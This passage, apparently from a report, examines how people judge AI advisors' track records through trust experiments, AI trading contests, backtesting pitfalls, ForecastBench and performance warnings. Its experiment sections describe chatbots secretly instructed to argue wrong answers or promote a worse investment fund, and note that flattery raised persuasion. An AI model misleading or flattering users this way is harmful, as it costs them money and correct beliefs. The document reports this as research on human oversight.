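Caring mostly about being exactly right makes sense in a contest that only the closest guess wins, but less sense for an investor, who will usually lose more from a large error than from a small one. This preference could also make overconfident advisors look good. In the earlier example of an event with a 70% chance, the advisor who said 70% had a better Brier score than the one who said 100%. With the square-root penalty, the advisor who said 100% looks far better, with an average penalty of 0.30 compared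 with 0.63 for the other. Dietvorst studied predictions of quantities, not probabilities, so this is only a guess about why overconfident advisors appeal to people.

### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

The algorithms in the early experiments were statistical formulas, and participants compared them with people who performed worse. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) instead recruited 900 people online and randomly assigned them to see identical records labelled as coming from AI models, people or dice.

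Each record was a row of eight successes and failures. Participants saw 24 records in random order and decided each time whether to "count on" the next result being a success. The experimenters picked one of these decisions at random and paid a bonus if it was right. They left out the fastest and slowest 5% of participants, as planned, and analysed the other 810.

The records came from real predictions and simulated dice. For the predictions, ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot saw whether a randomly chosen share rose or fell on each of five days, then predicted the sixth. A separate group of people did the same. For the dice, a computer chose a threshold, kept it fixed for the whole row and counted every roll above it as a success.

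The 24 records formed two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, one record was the other with every success and failure swapped, so a record with six successes had a partner with two. In the second kind, one record was the other in reverse order, so both had the same number of successes but one had most of them near the end. For the first kind, Herold and colleagues subtracted the share of mostly failed records that a participant counted on from the share of mostly successful ones. A score of 1 means that the participant counted on every mostly successful record and no others, and 0 means that the success rate made no difference. For the second kind, they subtracted the share for early successes from the share for late ones. The average scores were:

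| Label on the records | Reaction to a higher success rate | Reaction to later successes |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.56 | Near zero |
| Human | 0.61 | Near zero |
| Dice | 0.30 | −0.14 |

People treated the AI's record much more like a person's than like a series of dice rolls. They may have reacted slightly less to an AI's success rate than to a person's. This difference was significant in a regression that used each decision, but not in a simple comparison of the two groups' scores.

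The scores in the last column are hard to explain by a simple recency effect. If people gave the latest results more weight, they would have relied more often on advisors whose records ended in successes, and the scores would have been positive. The regression even found a small negative effect for the AI. But Boorman's volunteers were influenced most by an advisor's latest calls, possibly because they watched the results arrive one at a time, whereas Herold's participants saw all eight together and did not have to remember them. If so, an overseer might avoid some recency weighting by looking at the whole record at once.

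An average near zero could also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. In an unplanned analysis by Herold and colleagues, participants who did worse on reasoning tests tended to expect reversals from AI and human predictors, while those who did better hardly reacted to the order.

These scores measure how participants reacted, but not whether their conclusions were correct. Herold and colleagues deliberately set that question aside, and yes-or-no answers would make it hard to settle. Someone should count on the next success whether they think it has a 51% chance or a 95% chance. A score of 1 could therefore come from a careful participant or a very gullible one.

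A stronger reaction isn't necessarily a worse one. With the dice, the threshold stayed the same throughout each row, so past rolls were very useful for predicting the next one. If all six thresholds were equally likely, the chance of another success would be 70% after six successes in eight rolls and 30% after two. A participant who understood this would have scored 1, but the average score was 0.30.

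Daily share predictions are a much noisier test. If predictors' true hit rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, as in the earlier shrinkage example, six hits in eight predictions raise the expected hit rate to only 50.7%. People therefore reacted most strongly to the records that were probably least informative. The order of the dice rolls carried no information, and the negative score for timing looks like the gambler's fallacy.

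At the end, participants learned how many of their decisions had been right and chose between an AI's record and a person's for one last round. The experimenters had arranged the results so that the most common decisions were mostly right for half of the participants and mostly wrong for the others. Of the people who had judged human records, 75% chose the AI after favourable results and 88% after unfavourable ones. Of those who had judged AI records, 65% stayed with the AI after favourable results and 47% after unfavourable ones. Most of the dice group also chose the AI.

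Algorithm aversion would predict the opposite, but the choice doesn't show that people thought the AI was more accurate. They were paid for correctly guessing whether its next prediction would succeed, so an AI that was reliably wrong would have been as useful to them as one that was reliably right.

### Chatbots that were always right or always wrong

Most people now get advice from an AI in conversation, which a row of successes and failures leaves out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an advisor. Participants first answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with the advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

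Jones and colleagues told the advisor which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. They measured how often participants switched to the advisor's answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the chatbot persuaded 95% of students if it had been right all four times before, 80% if it had been right twice, and still 61% if it had been wrong all four times. In the second experiment, another 128 students never saw the correct answers. The chatbot then persuaded 90%, 88% and 89%, so its record made no difference.

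The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test for the chatbot. The fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer. The experimenters randomly decided who would see the correct answers. They also replaced the conversation with a one-line hint for about half of the participants. This table shows how many switched to the wrong answer:

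| Form of advice | Saw correct answers? | Advisor right four times | Advisor wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

People quickly learned which chatbot to trust only when they got feedback. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The 67% also shows that sensible learning can lead to mistakes, since these students gave up a correct answer because they had learned to trust the chatbot.

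Participants without feedback had some awareness of the errors. In the first four conversations, they were less likely to accept false claims than true ones. In the second experiment, they also said afterwards that the always-right chatbot had been wrong less often than the always-wrong one. But resisting a false claim didn't make them warier of the chatbot that made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

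The design also meant that participants could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one by how often it agreed with them, a clue that people often have and that Jaquiery and Yeung's participants could use. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had been right on two and wrong on two, and every chatbot, good or bad, agreed with the participant on exactly two. An overseer who is usually right about her subject would have a better chance of noticing a bad advisor without feedback.

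However, participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade with bad arguments, although few claimed to be advanced. Those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. Participants also had trouble telling an incompetent chatbot from a dishonest one. They thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong chatbot had made mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them, when only the second was true.

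### Errors by chatbots and errors by people

In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online talked either to OpenAI's GPT-5 or to another participant. They always saw the correct answers, and the advisor had been right on either all of the first four questions or half of them. The experimenters called every advisor simply "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 realised that it was an AI. This table shows how often the advisor won participants over on the fifth question:

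| Advisor | Right four times | Right twice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

Two errors greatly reduced trust in the chatbot but reduced trust in the human advisors little or not at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a similar difference in how people forgive errors. But even after its two errors, GPT-5 was about as persuasive as a human advisor with a perfect record. It had been more persuasive from the start. When participants disagreed with their advisor on the first question, they sided with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisors 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it if they see errors.

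The comparison isn't quite fair to the human advisors, who were ordinary participants and often had to defend an answer they didn't believe or couldn't explain. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. A listener who hears a bad argument for a correct answer has some reason to attribute the success to luck. The human advisors' records may therefore have counted for less because their explanations were poor, rather than because people apply different standards to humans.

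### If the feedback had been noisy

Jones and colleagues gave participants either feedback that was certain or no feedback, and they acknowledge that real feedback is often delayed, indirect or hard to trace to the advice. Applying their results to a field such as finance therefore requires inference.

After four questions with unambiguous feedback, a participant could easily tell a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong. An overseer would learn very little from four market predictions, because a system that guesses has a 52% chance of doing at least as well over four predictions as a system that is right 60% of the time. If she interpreted her results sensibly, she would be in almost the same position as the participants who got no feedback, and might follow a good system and a bad one about equally often.

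But people don't always interpret noisy results sensibly. An overseer might treat each loss as proof that the advice was wrong, and lose trust in a good system after a couple of unlucky outcomes. Noise could therefore produce either too much trust or too little. Which error is more common may depend on whether the early advice happens to succeed, but nobody has yet shown this with a chatbot whose good advice sometimes fails.

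### Longer explanations

In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of participants to adopt a wrong answer, compared with 17% for hints that recommended the same answer, so much of the effect came from the conversation itself. Conversation is sometimes useful, because a good explanation lets people check an answer for themselves, but people can also take an explanation's fluency as a sign of expertise.

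In experiments published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Training a model on raters' approval can likewise make its answers more convincing without making them more correct.

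Flattery may also help persuade people. Jones and colleagues used another AI model to label what the chatbots did in each conversation, and checked a sample of the labels against human ones. When a chatbot flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of winning the argument were about two and a half times as high. This held after they adjusted for how strongly the participant had disagreed at the start. Appealing to authority was associated with less success. These are correlations, so flattery may not have changed anyone's mind.

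### A chatbot that promoted the worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment on chatbot advice about a financial decision in which one choice was certain to be better. Participants decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. The first fund charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final balance, while the second charged 6 units per purchase and took 3%.

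Someone who invests 100 units each time has (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units left after fees in the first fund and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second. The index then affects both in the same way, so the second fund returns more whatever the market does, which economists call dominating the first. For someone who invests only 45 units, the first fund dominates. The switch comes at about 67 units, which is hard to see without doing the calculation.

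Of the 300 participants who had no advice, 64% chose the better fund. Another 600 talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, which had secret instructions to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. A further 600 used the same chatbot but believed that their bank provided it, and knew that the bank might earn a bonus depending on their choice. The last 600 talked to another participant, who earned a commission for selling one of the funds. This table shows how many people chose the better fund:

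| Source of advice | Advisor promoted the better fund | Advisor promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |

The neutral chatbot strongly swayed people toward whichever fund it promoted. If it promoted each fund half of the time, about 61% of its users would choose the better one, slightly fewer than with no advice. When the experimenters asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice didn't come from ignorance.

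Knowing about the bank's interest made no measurable difference. Participants didn't know which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they couldn't just do the opposite of what the chatbot recommended. They could have relied less on the chatbot and done the calculation themselves, but few seem to have. A smaller group talked to people who said they worked as financial advisors. These professionals influenced clients more than the other participants did, but less than the chatbot did.

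Greubel and colleagues examined the conversations to find reasons for the chatbot's advantage. It tended to write longer replies than the human advisors, but length and similar features explained little of the advantage. Ratings of each conversation's persuasiveness explained much more, but those ratings came from GPT-5 mini, which had also written the chatbot's replies and may have rated its own style more highly.

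Participants could rarely have detected the bad advice from their results alone. A participant who invested 100 units each time and picked the worse fund would end up with about 2% less than with the better one, while the index rose by 30% or fell by 10% in each of the six periods. A participant who looked only at her own balance would probably be pleased with the chatbot after a good run and annoyed with it after a bad one, whichever fund it had recommended. To catch the mistake, she would have to compare her balance with what the other fund would have paid.

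## The public records of AI traders and forecasters

Companies and researchers now publish the results of AI systems that trade in live markets or forecast real events, so an overseer can draw on more than her own experience with an AI advisor. Many of the trading contests lasted only a few weeks, so their winners may have been lucky. The forecasting records contain many more outcomes, so they support firmer conclusions.

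### Alpha Arena's first season

In October 2025 the American start-up Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each and let them trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days in a contest called Alpha Arena. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), all six received the same instructions and market data but no news, and each could take positions worth up to 20 times its stake.

Positions that large turn small price movements into big gains and losses. Nine days in, DeepSeek V3.1 was up 126% and Qwen3 Max was up 108%. Both models are Chinese, and Slashdot's *China's DeepSeek and Qwen AI Beat US Rivals In Crypto Trading Contest* carried the news while the contest was still running. A week later DeepSeek had lost more than half of its balance. The profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* imply these final results:

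| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −63% |

Headlines about the final results also compared China and the United States, as in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. But if the finishing order were random, the two Chinese models would take the top two places in one contest out of 15.

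Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, tested whether luck could explain the mid-contest results. He simulated a trader who bought and sold the same six currencies at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. About 10% of the simulated runs did as well as the model then in the lead. Among six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do that well was 47%. The chance that at least two would was about 11%, but DeepSeek and Qwen were trading the same currencies in the same fortnight and may have shared much of their luck. By the end of the contest, Ross saw no sign that any model had done better than random trading.

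Ross also bet $1 on Grok finishing last. The betting market gave this a 1% chance and his model gave it 9%, so by his estimate a $1 ticket was worth about $9. Grok finished fourth and he lost the dollar, but that result is almost no evidence of whether his estimate was good.

An overseer would have learned even less from counting successful trades than from the final balances. Protos reports that all six models made money on 25% to 30% of their trades, yet their results ranged from a 22% gain to a 63% loss. The difference came from how much they won or lost on each trade and how much they paid in fees.

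### Later contests

Nof1 held its next round from late November to early December 2025. Eight models traded contracts that tracked American technology shares. Every model entered four contests, with $10,000 in each. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the models together lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 results were profitable.

Grok 4.20, a newer version of the model that had lost 45% in the first season, led this time. It gained 34.6% in the contest where models could see how their rivals were doing, and 12.1% across all four contests. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* announced the win much as others had announced Qwen's. But even if all eight models had been equally good, the best of 32 independent results would typically have been about two standard deviations above the average.

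ThinkAdvisor also describes a comparison of 11 such contests by the blog Flat Circle. In every contest at least one model made money, but the median model did so in only two. If eight models each have a 30% chance of a profit, at least one will make a profit 94% of the time, so the existence of a profitable AI trader is very weak evidence that AI can trade well.

In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong gave ten models $100,000 each to trade, mainly in currencies. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports that after six weeks Qwen was up 9.9% and DeepSeek was down 15.1%, the worst result of the ten. The same press release also says that another model, Kimi, had the strongest return. DeepSeek's second place in Alpha Arena was a poor guide to this result, although the university tested a newer version.

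Short contests may reveal more about a model's trading habits than about its skill. In both Alpha Arena rounds, Claude rarely bet on falling prices and Gemini often did. Sina argues that such habits deserve more attention than the rankings. But some habits changed between rounds. Qwen made 43 trades in the whole first season, then 1,418 in a single contest of the second round. Nof1 also found that small changes in the wording of the instructions could greatly change how often a model traded and how much it risked. A trading record therefore reflects both the model and its instructions, so it is only a partial guide for an overseer who writes her own.

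The public records may also be unrepresentative. Magis' *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* calls the results so far "indistinguishable from random", but anyone who found a profitable method would have good reason to keep it secret. Companies that sell trading tools have the opposite incentive and will advertise any wins. The contests therefore can't show how good the best private systems are.

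### Two runs of the same model

Live contests usually give each model one attempt, so observers can't see how much its result would have varied. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this variation by running AI models repeatedly through the same past markets. Six models chose among 56 large American companies once a week in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of January to November 2026.

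Wang compared 54 pairs of runs in which the same model traded the same period with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random parts of a run. The returns in each pair differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In 2026 the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart.

In another 24 pairs of runs with the same model, period and seed, the returns still differed by 5.4 points on average. Wang had made small changes to the code between these runs, but language models also give different answers when asked the same thing twice.

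These figures show how many runs an overseer would need to compare two models. If returns follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, two runs of one model will differ by 2σ/√π on average, which is about 1.13σ. A difference of 5.2 points therefore implies that σ is about 4.6 points. If each model has n runs, the standard error of the gap between their averages is σ × √(2/n). Setting the true gap equal to two standard errors gives

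n = 8σ² / gap².

For a gap of 2 points, this is about 43 runs of each model. Other gaps give these results:

| True gap between the models | Chance that the worse model wins if each runs once | Runs of each model needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 44% | 170 |
| 2 points | 38% | 43 |
| 5 points | 22% | 7 |
| 8.7 points | 9% | 3 |

Even 43 runs per model would detect a 2-point gap at this threshold only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 86 runs per model.

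A 2-point difference in yearly returns matters a great deal to an investor, since it is larger than the typical mutual fund's yearly fee. But none of the contests described above ran each model anywhere near 43 times.

More runs also can't remove the luck of the market itself. If one model usually keeps 90% of its money in shares and another keeps 30%, 43 runs will reliably put the first model ahead in a rising market and behind in a falling one. In 2022 all six of Wang's models lost less than a fund that tracked the S&P 500 index, which fell 18.6%, largely because they held cash. In 2026 the fund rose 12.1%, and no model averaged more than 8.1%.

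### Separating exposure from alpha

Wang dealt with this by splitting each return into factor exposure and alpha. Factor exposure is the part that anyone could have earned by holding the same mix of broad investments. The method fits each run's daily returns, after subtracting what cash would have earned, to the formula

return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise.

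The market factor is the S&P 500 fund's return minus the return on cash. The other factors measure how much small companies beat large ones, growth shares beat the market, and recent winners beat recent losers. Each b shows how strongly the run's returns followed the corresponding factor, and b₁ is usually called beta.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 3.7% on average in 2022, nearly 15 points less than the S&P 500 fund. This looks like skill in avoiding losses, but it lost less because it was mostly not invested. Its average beta was 0.29, which means it took less than a third of the market's risk. After adjusting for this and the other three factors, its alpha was −3.0% a year.

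None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. On its own, this is weak evidence that the models had no skill, because the standard error of alpha in a typical run was 7.2 percentage points a year. A model with a true alpha of 2% would need about 52 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2, assuming average luck. The average alpha across all the runs is better evidence: it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a useful positive alpha unlikely for these models as a group.

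Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, used a more detailed method in a benchmark called KTD-FIN. Ten AI models traded the 300 shares in a major Chinese index, using historical prices from January 2024 to April 2026. For each day, Zhu and colleagues split every share's return into three parts:

share's return = common return + (style exposures × style returns) + remainder

The common return is the part of each share's return that all the shares had in common that day. The nine styles are characteristics such as momentum or volatility. Suppose a share rises 3% on a day when the common return is 1%, and its high volatility accounts for another 1.5%. The remaining 0.5% is specific to that share. A model with a tenth of its money in the share gets 0.05 percentage points of credit for selecting it. Zhu and colleagues add up these credits over all shares and days and call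 the total selection alpha.

This table shows the four models with the highest returns and the one with the lowest. The last three columns are in percentage points:

| Model | Total return | Common | Style | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
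| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The parts don't add up to the total because the total comes from each model's median run, while the parts are averages over its runs. Five of the ten models beat the index, which rose 36.9%, but only Claude had a selection alpha above zero. The four models with the worst selection alpha also traded the most, so trading costs may explain part of their losses.

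Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error for selection alpha, so Claude's 0.2 and Qwen's −0.7 shouldn't be treated as different. If a model is good at moving into the right style at the right time, KTD-FIN also attributes the profit to style rather than to the model's timing. Wang's models showed little skill at timing, at least in 2020. On average they had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked that February, 14% at its lowest point in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

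Some version of Qwen came first in Alpha Arena's first season, in the Hong Kong contest and in KTD-FIN. If every entrant had an equal chance in each of these contests and in Alpha Arena's second round, there would be only about a 3% chance that any one developer's models would win at least three of the four. That is suggestive, but patterns are easy to find after the fact, and Flat Circle alone counted 11 contests to choose from. KTD-FIN is the only one of the three wins with a breakdown of returns, and Qwen's lead there came from the market and the investment styles it favoured.

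### Random choices as a baseline

Comparing an advisor with random choices can reveal problems that a comparison with an index would miss. Wang's 56 companies are among the largest in America today, so most must have done well in the past. The shares the models bought beat the S&P 500 fund by a statistically significant 1.01% over the next 20 trading days, but the shares they sold also beat it, by 0.94%.

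Wang therefore replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real trades of a model with no skill should rank, on average, at the 50th percentile of these random versions. Over the following five days, the trades in the 91 runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while chance would produce four or five at each end. A company could have published several impressive runs and left out the rest.

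This test uses each of the 9,101 trades, so it provides much more information than a single total return. But because it keeps the sector and the day fixed, it can't detect skill in choosing sectors or timing trades. Wang ran a separate test on whole portfolios that allowed replacements from any sector, and the models ranked at the 55th percentile.

Including a random trader in a comparison can also show that a ranking is unreliable. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, compared twelve trading methods in simulated markets. Five methods used AI models and one traded at random. Xue ranked them by Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much returns vary. In volatile markets with only two assets, the random method ranked fifth, above all five AI models, when every order went through immediately at the closing price. After Xue added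 delays and more realistic costs, the random method fell to tenth, below all five. Each test lasted only twelve decisions and the scores overlapped heavily, so neither ranking shows which method is better. An overseer who saw only one ranking wouldn't know that it depended on assumptions about how trades were executed.

Simple rules are another useful baseline. Wang included a rule that buys shares whose prices are trending upwards. It gained 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any of the AI models.

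### When the advisor has already seen the answers

Wang and KTD-FIN used past markets because tests on them can be repeated, but an AI model may have learned what happened in them from its training data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. A human advisor who made "predictions" about 2022 after living through it would have a similar advantage, and few clients would accept them as a track record.

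Both benchmarks therefore replaced company names and dates with codes. Zhu and colleagues tested the disguise by asking ten AI models to identify the shares and dates, and none got both roughly right more than 1.5% of the time. When one model saw only company codes and no prices, it traded if the codes were real and kept all its money in cash if they were disguised.

What models remember from training may not raise their returns much. In Wang's runs, showing the models real names and dates raised returns by 1.3 points on average, mostly because the models then held more shares, and it didn't improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts. Models might make better use of the same memories in a different task, so a record from before the end of a model's training is still suspect.

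A test can also accidentally use information that was not available at the time of the trade. Wang tried a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When he used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.07%. Many of the headlines had appeared in the evening, after the market had set the closing price used in the first version.

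### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Forecasting contests avoid some of these problems, because forecasters can't already know the outcomes and hundreds of questions can resolve within weeks. The best-known example for AI is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were exceptionally accurate.

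ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are about regularly published figures, such as share prices or economic statistics, and a computer generates them from templates. Market questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events, so they are more often about one-off events that require judgment.

In early 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 in Brier score, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds. A forecaster who always gave the exact chance of each event would have the same lead over one who was always 13 percentage points off. Based on the trend, Bastani and colleagues expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

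It seems to have happened earlier than their central estimate. In summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system performed best, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. In a preliminary ranking using only dataset questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

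"Statistically indistinguishable" here means that the data are compatible with either equal accuracy or a modest difference. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. With fewer questions, it would have been even easier for a system to count as indistinguishable. To establish parity more firmly, the institute would need to show that any remaining gap is too small to matter.

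The human forecasts in the comparison are also out of date. Superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, and none of those questions overlap with the ones the latest AI systems answered. The institute compares the two groups by statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It also warned that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

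Even so, this is much stronger evidence of skill than any of the trading contests provide. The AI systems improved steadily over more than a year and did well on many different questions. But the roughly 225 resolved questions behind a preliminary ranking probably amount to fewer than 225 independent tests, since a general rise in share prices could settle many of them at once.

For market questions, an overseer also needs to know whether an AI forecast improves on the market price, which she can usually look up herself. Cassi's system compares its forecast with that price and reconsiders if the two are far apart. According to Bastani and colleagues, this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the gap that then separated AI from the superforecasters. Some of the system's accuracy on those questions therefore comes from the people who set the price,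 so ranking above superforecasters doesn't show that its forecasts add any information to the market price.

### Scoring rivals on the same questions

Overseers with fewer resolved questions can still learn more from them by giving every advisor the same ones. Suppose that each event really has a 70% chance. One advisor says 70% every time and the other says 60%, so their average Brier scores will be 0.21 and 0.22. This table shows the scores on a single question:

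| Outcome | Advisor who says 70% | Advisor who says 60% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

Each advisor's score depends heavily on luck, but when two advisors answer the same questions, the same luck affects both, so the difference between their scores varies less. They would need to answer about 340 questions in common for the average difference to equal two standard errors. If they answered separate sets, each would need about 1,680. The reduction would usually be greater in practice, because real questions also vary in difficulty.

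Pairing advisors on the same questions shows only which one is better on those questions, and both may be bad. Pairing is impossible if the advisors had no questions in common, as with ForecastBench's superforecasters and its latest AI systems.

Difficulty adjustment tries to make scores on different question sets comparable by using forecasters who have answered both sets. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 on a set of questions where a reference system scored 0.15, and a new AI system later scored 0.12 on a set where the same reference system scored 0.20. The superforecasters have the better (lower) raw score, but they beat the reference system by 0.05, while the new AI system beat it by 0.08. The later questions were apparently harder, and after adjustment the new system ranks higher.

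This adjustment works only if the reference is equally good on both sets of questions. An old AI model may do worse on later questions, even if they are no harder, because its knowledge stops at the end of its training. The adjustment would then overestimate their difficulty and give newer systems too much credit.

### Scoring without waiting for the outcome

Another approach is to compare forecasts with a crowd's forecast, such as the average of many forecasters or the price in a betting market. If an event's true chance is p and an advisor says f, the advisor's expected Brier score is

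p × (1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first part is unavoidable noise, and only the second part depends on the advisor. If the crowd is right about p, an overseer can calculate the second part, and so compare advisors, before seeing any outcomes. With a crowd forecast of 70%, the second part is 0.0025 for an advisor who says 65% and 0.04 for one who says 50%.

This method rewards agreement with the crowd, so it is poor at finding an advisor who knows more than the crowd. If the true chance is 90% and the crowd says 70%, an advisor who correctly says 90% gets the same penalty as one who says 50%. An advisor who copies the crowd gets a perfect score. An overseer can reduce both problems by scoring advisors against the crowd's forecast from some weeks later, which they couldn't have copied and which should reflect newer information. But an advisor who sees something the crowd never notices before the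 event still gets no credit for it.

Overseers can also check whether an advisor's forecasts are consistent with each other. In 2024, Daniel Paleka and colleagues proposed measuring a forecaster's inconsistency by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against it. Suppose an AI system gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an American presidential election. If it were willing to bet at those odds, someone could sell it a ticket on each party for $0.60, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least $0.20.

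"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" describes a way to generate sets of logically related questions automatically, so that AI systems can be tested on any number of them without waiting for events. Systems with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Inconsistency is therefore a useful early warning of poor forecasts, particularly for questions that won't resolve for years.

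A consistent forecaster can still be ignorant. If the chance of rain is 70%, an advisor who gives rain 10% and no rain 90% is consistent but badly wrong. A developer could also add a step that adjusts a system's answers until they fit together, which would improve its consistency score without necessarily giving it any new information about the world. Once developers know that overseers check consistency, good scores may become easier to achieve and less closely related to accuracy.

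## Tests of warnings, displays and other aids for the judge

Regulators and researchers have tried many ways of helping people judge advisors, from printed warnings to lessons about AI. Some changed people's choices, while others changed only how much people said they trusted the advisor. A client who becomes equally suspicious of every advisor will drop the skilled ones too, so lower trust isn't an improvement in itself.

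Researchers who study AI advice often measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition under which people rely appropriately on AI advice if they can tell whether it is correct and act accordingly. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. These terms fit puzzles better than markets, because an overseer in a market can lose money without having over-relied on the advice.

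### Warnings about past performance

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a warning in mutual fund advertisements that quote past returns, usually worded "Past performance does not guarantee future results." Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested the required warning by showing people advertisements for successful funds. According to CBS News, some advertisements had no warning and others displayed it more or less prominently. People who saw the warning were just as likely to invest as people who didn't, and they expected the same returns.

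Mercer and colleagues had more success with a stronger warning. It told investors that funds that had beaten their peers generally don't keep doing so, and that "strong past performance is often a matter of chance" (quoted in Newall and Parker, *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*).

In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) examined why the standard warning fails. In their first experiment, 167 people compared two advertised funds with the same average return. One fund's returns had risen steadily for 4, 7 or 11 quarters, and the other's had no pattern. On a nine-point scale, the average preference for the rising fund was 5.6 after 4 quarters, 6.1 after 7 and 7.0 after 11. The warning made no difference, although 81% of the people who had seen it recognised it afterwards.

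These people had read the warning. They mostly took it to mean that past performance is a helpful but uncertain guide, and tended to disagree that it meant past performance is irrelevant. Johnson and colleagues call this a misapplication, but the reading is defensible because Fama and French found signs that managers differ in skill, which means past returns do carry a little information. The participants probably overestimated how much.

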